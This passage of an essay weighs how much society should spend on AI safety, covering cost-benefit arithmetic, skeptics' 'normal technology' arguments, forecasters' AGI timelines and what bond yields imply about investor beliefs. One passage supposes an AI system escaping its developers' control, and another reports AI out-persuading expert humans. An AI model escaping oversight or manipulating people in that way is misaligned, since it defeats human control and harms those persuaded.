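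The 2015 paper counts only lost consumption. The 2020 paper adds catastrophes that kill people, and preventing both kinds is still worth less than the combined value of preventing each alone. Extinction adds an effect in the opposite direction, because protection from one danger is more useful if another won't kill you anyway. Two independent 10% risks of extinction leave an 81% chance of surviving both. Removing one raises this by 9 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by 10. With 1% risks, the difference is negligible.

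Weighing each project's costs and benefits separately works well enough for a dam or a road, where both are small compared with the whole economy, but badly for anything large enough to be a society's main priority. Martin and Pindyck estimate that avoiding major pandemics alone is worth more than 10% of consumption, so a government that spent a tenth of GDP on AI would have to reconsider what it could still afford to do about disease.

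### Whether there is anything to buy

The most common objection to a huge programme is that nobody knows which efforts work. Both α and φ in Jones's formula are guesses. Some efforts might do harm, as Karnofsky warned when he told readers not to rush into action.

Shulman and Thornley avoid part of this difficulty by starting with a list of things the American government could fund over ten years, such as detecting new pathogens in waste water, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They estimate that the list would cost less than $400 billion and claim that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value of life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7% a year), saving them would be worth $646 billion.

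Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and consider whether the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure seems a fair guess for the whole list, but it doesn't show how much the AI programmes would achieve. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year, which is about one three-hundredth of the 1% of GDP that Jones considers a minimum. Jones estimates what safety would be worth, while Shulman and Thornley estimate the price of the projects they can name, and for now people can name far fewer projects than the value of safety would justify funding.

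Ignorance about what works is partly a reason to spend, because research can reduce it. Suppose that $10 billion of research has a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that removes a tenth of a 1% risk. On average, it would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, saving 34,000 lives among 340 million Americans, worth $340 billion. The research would be well worth its cost even though it would probably fail. The same reasoning doesn't support spending $310 billion a year immediately, because most of the money would go to projects that nobody has yet shown to work.

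Money may also be the wrong measure, because safety research needs computing power and skilled people who take years to train. A government that suddenly multiplied its safety budget by a hundred might mostly raise the salaries of the few hundred or few thousand people who already do the work. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety research uses the same computing power that companies use to make models more capable, so doing more of it means doing less capability work unless society builds more data centres.

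If trained people are scarce, it is better to start early. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want their advice. A response can also be large without much public spending, because governments can obtain some scarce inputs by law. A rule that made companies reserve a tenth of their computing power for safety research would cost the government little, though the companies and their customers would pay for it.

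### False alarms and the value of waiting

If the forecast is wrong, the resources spent preparing for it could have gone to something else. Pausing AI development by mistake would be worse than funding unneeded research, because a pause would delay new medicines as well as waste money. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that the 2023 open letter in which prominent people called for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

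That judgement dates from June 2026, and the absence of a disaster since then is weak evidence about whether the precaution was sensible. People don't regret buying fire insurance just because their house didn't burn down. The better reply is that the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Ten billion dollars of unnecessary research would cost each American about $30, and some of the results would be useful anyway. Closing the data centres would cost far more. Ord also warns that if forecasters name a year and it passes without incident, the public may stop trusting them and everyone associated with them. These are good reasons to start with measures that would do little harm if the predictions were wrong.

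A government might also prefer to wait for better information. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise from climate economics that compares a planner who acts now with one who first learns how sensitive the climate is. The benefit of waiting is proportional to how much the uncertainty shrinks in the meantime, and the planner must weigh it against a penalty for irreversible damage. Waiting can be best if the planner learns fast and the damage comes slowly, but acting early is better if the planner learns slowly and the tipping point may be near.

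AI seems closer to the second case, though not in every way. Ord argues that uncertainty about the date will probably last until the change arrives, when only the crudest responses will be possible. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year still has to prepare, even though it probably won't erupt. But people can learn some of what they need to know only by building the machines. *Technology Speed Limits* models learning both by developing a technology and by waiting, and finds that restraint today has a value of its own because it preserves the option to stop later if the news is bad.

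Safety research may also become more productive as the models available to study improve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one. A government should therefore hold back some of its spending, but it shouldn't delay work that takes years to produce results. Ord uses the example of a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to training researchers or setting up an inspectorate, which a government can't do quickly once the danger proves real but can cancel if it doesn't.

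### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

When the stakes are large enough, expected value can favour an action that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose that 10²⁴ people could live in the future if civilisation survives, and that some action has one chance in 10¹⁸ of saving them. Its expected benefit is a million lives, ten times that of an action certain to save 100,000 people today. Anyone who posits a large enough future can justify almost any action this way. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it lets tiny probabilities of vast stakes outweigh everything else, and many of them consider this a flaw.

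Shulman and Thornley take a related worry seriously, though both are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters a great deal. They write that if losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today to reduce that risk even very slightly. Governments could cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or give researchers large salaries to work on something harmless. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the argument would justify policies too extreme for it to guide a government.

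Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, avoid the problem by counting only people alive today. With eight billion lives at stake instead of 10²⁴, one chance in 10¹⁸ counts for practically nothing, so a case for action needs ordinary probabilities. One per cent in a decade is such a probability, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that it is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

Part of the objection remains. If a life is valued at $10 million, a ten-year programme that costs $10 billion is justified if it saves 1,000 Americans on average. Lowering the chance of extinction by three in a million would be enough, but a programme that did only that would almost certainly make no difference. Road safety laws also save lives by cutting small risks, but those risks are largely separate, so across a whole country the laws are nearly guaranteed to save lives, whereas an AI programme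 could save everyone or no one.

It is reasonable to distrust very small probabilities because they are usually invented. Nobody can tell whether a programme lowers a risk by three in a million or raises it by as much. A claim of one in a thousand is easier to argue about, and those who fund AI safety should want arguments for effects closer to that size. It is less reasonable to ignore every probability below a cut-off, as some people would, because any cut-off is arbitrary and someone can divide a serious risk into parts that each fall below it. Ten thousand programmes that each lowered a risk by one in a million would together remove a 1% risk, and a government that rejected each of them as too improbable would leave the whole risk in place.

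### How far this is from reorganisation

The size of the response these arguments support depends mostly on the risk a person accepts and how much useful work there is to fund.

The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's list is easy to defend. It costs about 0.003% of American GDP a year, and even someone who thinks the forecast is probably wrong could support it. Worldwide spending may already have reached that amount, depending on what counts as safety work. Much larger budgets, in the tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, also look reasonable at a 1% risk, provided they grow as researchers show results. So do laws that require testing and accident reporting, because they cost little and produce information that would help in deciding whether to do more.

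Spending one per cent of GDP is harder to justify today. At a 1% risk of extinction, the spending is worthwhile only if each $310 billion cuts that risk by about one in ten thousand, and people would first have to find projects that could use that much money so effectively. Even this would not reorganise society. The United States spends about three times as much on defence, and most Americans would not call defence their country's main purpose. Taxes would rise a little and some engineers would change jobs, but life would otherwise change little.

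Spending on the scale of a reorganisation would be justified only if the risk were thought much higher. If the risk of extinction within ten years is 10%, and money is as effective as in Jones's baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP, even without counting people not yet born. That is nearly the share that Americans spend on health care. A government that accepted these estimates would have to put steering AI ahead of most of what it now does.

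## Why many informed people doubt the prediction

The budgets in the previous section make sense only if claims 1 to 3 are true. Many people who know AI well reject claim 1 or claim 2, and if they are right, that is enough to explain why society has not reorganised.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They do expect AI to be transformative, comparing it to electricity and predicting that it will change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the industrial revolution is too small a comparison for the amount of automation they foresee. But they deny that the change will be sudden, or that anything a company builds in its laboratory could bring it about by itself.

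They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop methods, such as a more capable language model. Companies build products from these methods, such as a program that writes software on request. Early users find out what the products are good for. Finally, organisations, professions and laws adapt, which takes decades because many people have to change how they work together.

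*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates the last stage with factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing only the steam equipment with electric generators, which did not work. The gains came when they realised that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, and reorganised their factories around the assembly line, with new training, hiring practices and labour laws. This reorganisation took 40 years, and a better generator would not have made it much quicker.

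So someone can accept every report of rapid progress in AI and still reject claim 1. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people who found it disappointing came to accept the "normal" view. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. The strength of a new model is therefore not evidence for or against their view. This means that the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't undermine it, but also that it is hard to test with better models.

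Software is the best place to test the prediction against evidence about work, because programmers took up AI early and few regulations slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They explain the gap by arguing that AI has mostly sped up building software, rather than deciding what to build or checking and answering for the result. If building is a third of the work, as Narayanan suggests, making it eight times faster raises total output by about 41%. Faster building alone cannot raise output by more than 50%, which is the gain if building takes no time at all.

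Lines of code are a crude measure of speed, but the 30% is roughly what this arithmetic predicts. The ceiling lasts only while people do the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing both, partly because today's AI is unreliable and partly because societies can require human accountability by law, though the second reason is as much a hope about politics as a forecast.

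Employment figures also largely fit their view. Federal Reserve economists whom they cite found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Companies often blame AI for layoffs, but 59% of hiring managers in one survey admitted emphasising AI because it sounds better than financial trouble. New York requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and by late May 2026 only one company had reported that it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds that more than three years after ChatGPT came out, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

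Poor reliability may be one reason for the slow pace. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, so a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Both agents would score 70% on standard tests. When Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

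Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems as Good imagined, is harder to reconcile with this view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan accepted that companies could achieve it in the laboratory, and he defended his framework as correct "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He still expected no sudden transformation. A system can improve itself by testing many small changes to its own design and keeping the ones that work, without replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas drive the field. A superintelligent medical researcher would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

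Clinical trials slow down cures, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Nor would an AI system that escaped its developers' control, which could do damage however slowly offices adopt chatbots. Slow adoption therefore supports their argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. For safety, they argue separately that people can keep AI under control and strengthen society's defences, much as they did against computer worms. The "normal" view is therefore a strong objection to claim 1 and a weaker one to claim 2.

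Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, and by persuasion they meant getting people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so this result comes close to refuting the prediction but does not. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that if so, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

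### What forecasters expect

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. Many others give dates, though for events that they define differently. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The dates below from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, come from its question list of July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo leads AI Futures, the group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*. Toby Ord's collection of dates for Forethought includes Kokotajlo's, Ord's own and those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI.

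| Forecaster | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI, which passes harder tests that include assembling a model car | October 2032 |
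| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Someone who gives both answers therefore puts the chance of such AI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). That is one of the slowest forecasts in the table, but it is close to Karnofsky's in 2021, when he gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and wrote a series to raise the alarm.

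Single dates also make the forecasters look further apart than they are. Kokotajlo thinks there is only a 27% chance that the event he forecasts will happen by 2028, and at least a 10% chance that it won't have happened by 2050. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He observes that people who warn of AI within a few years often mean that it could happen that soon, while more conservative people stress that 10 or 20 years is more likely, and both can be right.

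Most forecasts have moved earlier. In 2008 Aaronson guessed in *The Singularity Is Far* that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", and no middle estimate in the table is nearly that late. According to Forethought, the average wait for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) forecast on Metaculus fell within five years from about 50 years to about 5. AI researchers' forecasts became about 30% shorter between surveys in 2022 and 2023.

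A revised forecast doesn't prove that the old one was too slow, because forecasters can all overreact at the same time. Test results are better evidence because they measure what AI has already done. The Forecasting Research Institute compared them with its experts' predictions in another 2026 report and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AI Futures relies on a trend in such results. In its April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year.

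Kokotajlo has moved his own predicted date later by a few years since 2023. His record also suggests that fast forecasts go wrong in predicting AI's effects on society. In 2021 he described what AI would be like in 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". But his predictions about social effects mostly did not even get the direction right, as he has since conceded. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities are easier to predict than consequences.

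### Missed dates

Forecasts of a technological transformation have a long history of failure. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). In 1965 I. J. Good thought that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. The same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

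Recent examples come from equally well-informed people. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Narayanan points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they use AI enthusiastically. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecasting that AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His chief product officer was more certain, promising that ChatGPT would be filling out forms and booking restaurants, "no question".

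These failed predictions are a fair reason to trust the forecasters less. But until an event happens, every predicted date for it has either passed or not yet arrived, so there would be failed predictions whether or not the event was near. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on Aaronson's post, writing that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five years away.

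A forecast can also be based on the record of failure alone. People have worked on AI for about 70 years without building a machine that matches them at everything. If each year has the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 22% chance of success in the next 20 years (20/91). That starting point is too generous because it gives the first year an even chance. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300 instead, the result falls to 5% (20/389). These calculations leave out everything people have learned about AI since the 1950s, and both results are too large to ignore.

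### Witnesses with something to sell

The people who predict the fastest change often profit from the prediction. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, and Thompson reports that Clark puts the chance at 60% by 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and the belief that AI will soon be that powerful helps the company raise money. *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (Spinellis, 2026) satirises this arrangement by describing AGI as always one year away, so that executives can announce it and investors can fund it without ever having to explain why it hasn't arrived.

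People who warn about AI can be self-interested too. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of the chief executives among them of wanting regulation that would shut out new competitors. Andreessen has money in AI companies that regulation might burden, so by his own standard his accusation is suspect too.

People with a financial interest in a prediction can still be right. If Clark would have made the same prediction whether or not it was true, listeners should disregard it rather than treat it as evidence for the opposite. Listeners who disregard everyone with a product to sell can still consult the superforecasters and many academics. Hinton is more disinterested than Clark, having left his job at Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, but his prediction about radiologists shows that disinterested people can be badly wrong. Doubters have motives too.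 In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens (2026) suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting the same.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Some careful people distrust the argument for a singularity even though they can't say what is wrong with it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A crank's rewriting of ancient history had convinced him, then a rebuttal did, and then the crank's reply convinced him again. He concluded that a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything in a field he didn't know, so he would do better to ignore such arguments and trust the experts.

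People can have good reason to doubt a claim even when they cannot refute the case for it. Suppose that someone gives a claim a 1% chance, and that clever advocates can make 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones sound irrefutable. Hearing a case that sounds irrefutable should then raise the person's estimate only to 1.5%. If advocates could do this for only 10% of false claims, the estimate should rise to 8%. False claims about the singularity are easy to defend because nobody can check them yet. Aaronson argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that a lack of counterarguments means less the further into the future a claim reaches, since people may later discover a reason against it.

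But under Alexander's policy, people should fall back on expert opinion, and the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a credence of about 40% by 2050. More of the case now consists of measurements, which a listener can check without having to trust a clever advocate. Alexander also thought it was good that a few people take strange arguments seriously, because they are the ones who notice when everybody else is wrong. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

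### What the two sides disagree about

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is less about AI than about how technology changes. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he expects a faster-improving one to replace it every time, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone can agree with him about the history of computer chips and still doubt that there will always be a successor. Others doubt the prediction's assumptions about institutions. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi complain that people who write about AGI treat it as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

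*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts, compared with 19% about current facts and 11% about values.

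Human extinction is unacceptable to both Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. If LeCun is typical, informed doubters are calm because they expect things to go well, and evidence could change their minds.

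The study's podcast guests are not a random sample of informed people, and speakers often leave their values unstated. The study used models to infer these values, but may have missed some disagreements about them. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that the two camps disagree about things anyone could observe, such as how fast people are adopting AI. Those who think adoption is fast point to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of those users used one on any given day.

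### How sure a doubter has to be

All of these doubts are reasons to lower a credence. Whether they justify inaction depends on how low it ends up.

A reader may be undecided between Kokotajlo and a forecaster who expects a much later date. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next and 13% on the one after, for a total of 76% by January 2037. If a hypothetical second forecaster says 5%, a reader who trusts them equally should put the probability at 40.5%. A reader who places 90% of their trust in the second forecaster should still put it at about 12%. Even if the second forecaster said zero, that reader's probability would be 7.6%, and to get below 1% they would have to give Kokotajlo less than one seventy-sixth of their trust.

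Averaging forecasters' dates instead of their probabilities would be a mistake. If one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2060, someone who plans for the average, 2045, ignores the possibility that the first is right.

Kokotajlo's prediction is about expert-level AI, which might not transform society quickly. A reader who gives Narayanan and Kapoor a 50% chance of being right that it won't would halve the 12%, leaving a 6% chance of a rapid transformation within about ten years. If a rapid transformation has a 10% chance of killing everyone (another invented figure), the risk of extinction is 0.6%. Someone who mostly agrees with the doubters would therefore still estimate a risk not far below the 1% that Jones called cautious.

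The next table uses the previous section's 10% and its value of $10 million per life. It shows what probability someone would need to give a rapid transformation within ten years in order to support each response.

| American spending over ten years | Assumed effect | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in total | Removes 1% of the risk | 0.3% |
| 1% of GDP a year | Removes 10% of the risk | 9% |
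| About 8% of GDP a year | As in Jones's model | 50% |

The reader whose credence is 6% should support the $10 billion programme, but should reject the second programme unless the money would achieve more than the table assumes, and should reject the third regardless. If a rapid transformation has a 1% chance of killing everyone, instead of 10%, the credence needed to justify the cheapest programme rises to 3%, and Jones's model would not justify the largest even if the transformation were certain.

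Doubt alone can therefore justify refusing to reorganise society. On these figures, a person only has to think that a rapid transformation within ten years is less likely than not. To justify doing nothing at all, they would have to be more than 99.7% sure that it won't happen. Few of the doubters' arguments could support such confidence, since even the less generous calculation from AI's record of failure gives a 2.6% chance of human-level AI in the next ten years. Someone who opposes even the cheapest programme needs another reason, such as believing that it would achieve nothing.

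## What financial markets suggest investors believe

Investors who lend money for thirty years can lose a lot of it if they misjudge the future, whereas forecasters who answer surveys lose nothing by being wrong. Some economists have therefore looked for evidence of investors' beliefs about transformative AI in the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

Someone who expects to die next year has little reason to save. Neither does someone who expects to be enormously rich by then, because an extra thousand dollars would hardly matter to them. Both would rather spend now, and borrow to do it if they can. If many people had either expectation, few would lend, many would want to borrow, and interest rates would rise until lending became attractive again. A low real interest rate on long loans therefore suggests that lenders expect neither an early death nor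 sudden riches.

### The interest-rate rule

Suppose somebody consumes *c*₀ this year and expects to consume *c*₁ next year. If they lend one more dollar, they lose u′(*c*₀), the satisfaction it would have bought today. If they are still alive next year, they get back 1 + *r* dollars after inflation, and each of those adds u′(*c*₁). They care a little less about next year because they are impatient, at a rate ρ, and they have a chance δ of dying first. They will lend up to the point where the loss equals the expected gain:

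u′(*c*₀) = (1 − δ)(1 + *r*) u′(*c*₁) / (1 + ρ)

Economists often assume that u′(*c*) = *c*^(−γ). The curvature term γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows at a rate *g*, the condition becomes

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^γ / (1 − δ)

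and for small numbers this is roughly

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

So the real interest rate roughly equals impatience, plus the yearly chance of death, plus expected consumption growth times the curvature term.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this rule to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They argued that well-behaved AI would raise *g* and AI that threatened to kill everyone would raise δ, so investors who expected either would demand higher real rates. In their example, impatience is 1% and γ is 1. With growth of 2% a year and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. No real rate in their data exceeded 5%.

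Extinction risk has a much smaller effect. A 2% chance of extinction every year would raise the rate in the same example only from 3% to 5%, although a risk of that size, lasting thirty years, would give humanity a 45% chance of dying out. The risks that justified the budgets discussed earlier would be even harder to detect in interest rates. A 1% risk of extinction within ten years is about 0.1% a year, so it would add a tenth of a percentage point to the ten-year rate. A 10% risk within ten years, enough to justify reorganising society according to Jones's model, would add only about one point.

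### How much a mere chance would add

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. Most people who take the idea seriously are less than certain, and that makes a large difference to the price of a bond.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that 30% growth will begin ten years from now. If it does, consumption will grow about 190-fold over the following twenty years, and the payment from a thirty-year bond will be worth almost nothing to anyone that rich. The bond is therefore worth about half as much today as it would be if nobody expected transformative AI. Spread over thirty years, that discount adds only 2.4 percentage points a year to the interest rate. The table shows the results for other probabilities, and for extinction in ten years instead of fast growth. All the calculations assume impatience of 1%, ordinary growth of 2% and a γ of 1.

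| Chance of the event in ten years' time | 30-year real rate if the event is 30% growth | 30-year real rate if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% | 11.2% |

The two columns are nearly the same because a bond is almost useless to its owner in both cases. Interest rates therefore cannot show whether investors expect a wonderful outcome or a terrible one.

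Published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive lead to interest rates within the table's range when used in a similar model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) put two sets of dates into a model like the one Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used. The thirty-year real rate was 7.2% with dates from Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological anchors method, and 5.7% with dates from Metaculus.

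Actual rates have been much lower. The American thirty-year real rate was below zero in March 2022, ended that year at 1.6% and was about 2.5% in 2025. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so a lender who holds it to the end will get back about 30% of the purchasing power they lent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for several decades or investors were badly underestimating it. They were most confident that investors rejected timelines of under ten years.

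That is right if it means that investors were not close to certain of explosive growth within ten years. It is much less clear that they gave it no real chance. To tell, we would need to know what the real rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI, and nobody knows that. If that rate would be 2%, an actual rate of 2.5% could reflect a 14% chance that the bond will be worthless to its owner by the time it matures. If it would be 1%, the actual rate could reflect a 36% chance, and if it would be 3%, as in the example, the actual rate could not reflect any such chance.

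Real rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Ageing populations save more, which pushes rates down, and government borrowing pushes them up. Real rates rose by more than 1.6 points during 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. By the arithmetic above, a rise of that size would correspond to a 38% chance of a transformation. Chow and colleagues expect the effect of 30% growth to outweigh such influences, which it would if investors were sure of that growth. But a 10% chance adds only 0.4 points, and ordinary events can mask a change of that size within a few weeks.

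### Whether rates follow the rule

The argument also depends on real interest rates behaving as the rule predicts. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tests the prediction about growth. Economists who study the question usually calculate real rates by estimating expected inflation from past inflation and subtracting it from ordinary interest rates, which can be badly wrong when inflation is changing fast. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, whose yields are already real rates. When these yields were high, the economy tended to grow faster over the next ten, fifteen or twenty years.

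This result is based on few independent observations. The American series begins in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so only about four starting years are followed by a full twenty years of growth data, and those periods mostly overlap. The second test is broader. Chow and colleagues took ten-year growth and inflation forecasts from professional forecasters in 89 countries and compared them with ten-year interest rates, after subtracting expected inflation and an allowance for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and tended to rise when their growth forecasts rose.

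This is reasonable evidence for ordinary differences in growth, though some earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Most of those studies used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. Nobody has observed an economy whose investors expected 30% growth, so the 31% figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

There is hardly any direct evidence about how people respond to extinction risk, so the nearest evidence comes from people who learn something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War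 saved less. People therefore appear to plan less for a future they may not live to see. But a patient with a genetic test result has much better grounds for changing their plans than an investor who has read a forecast about AI.

### What happened when companies released new models

A different method does not require knowing what the rate would be without AI. If investors care about transformative AI, bond yields should change when investors learn something important about it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for such changes around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It uses ordinary US government bonds maturing in one to thirty years and inflation-linked ones maturing in two to twenty.

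Andrews and Farboodi measured yields from thirty trading days before each model release to thirty trading days after it, then repeated the analysis with fifteen days on either side. Yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted for weeks. It usually began ten to fifteen days before the release, possibly because outside testers had early access to some of the models.

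To test whether this was luck, they also measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. After a correction for the number of bonds examined, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time with the fifteen-day window and 13% with the thirty-day window. A stricter test gave 8% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

The result is clearer when Andrews and Farboodi divide the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around them. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13, and yields fell significantly only around the 17. For these, chance would produce a result this extreme about 0.7% of the time with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one. The decline persisted when they dropped any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.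 Yields still fell when they dropped two or three releases, though for some combinations the decline was no longer statistically significant.

The fall in yields makes the interest-rate rule harder to use. Yields should rise if news of faster progress makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. On the simplest reading, each release made investors less optimistic about growth or led them to think an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) less likely. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) discussed an earlier version of the paper, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and answered "No". The 2026 version also finds that yields fell, but concludes that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, because news about it affects bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

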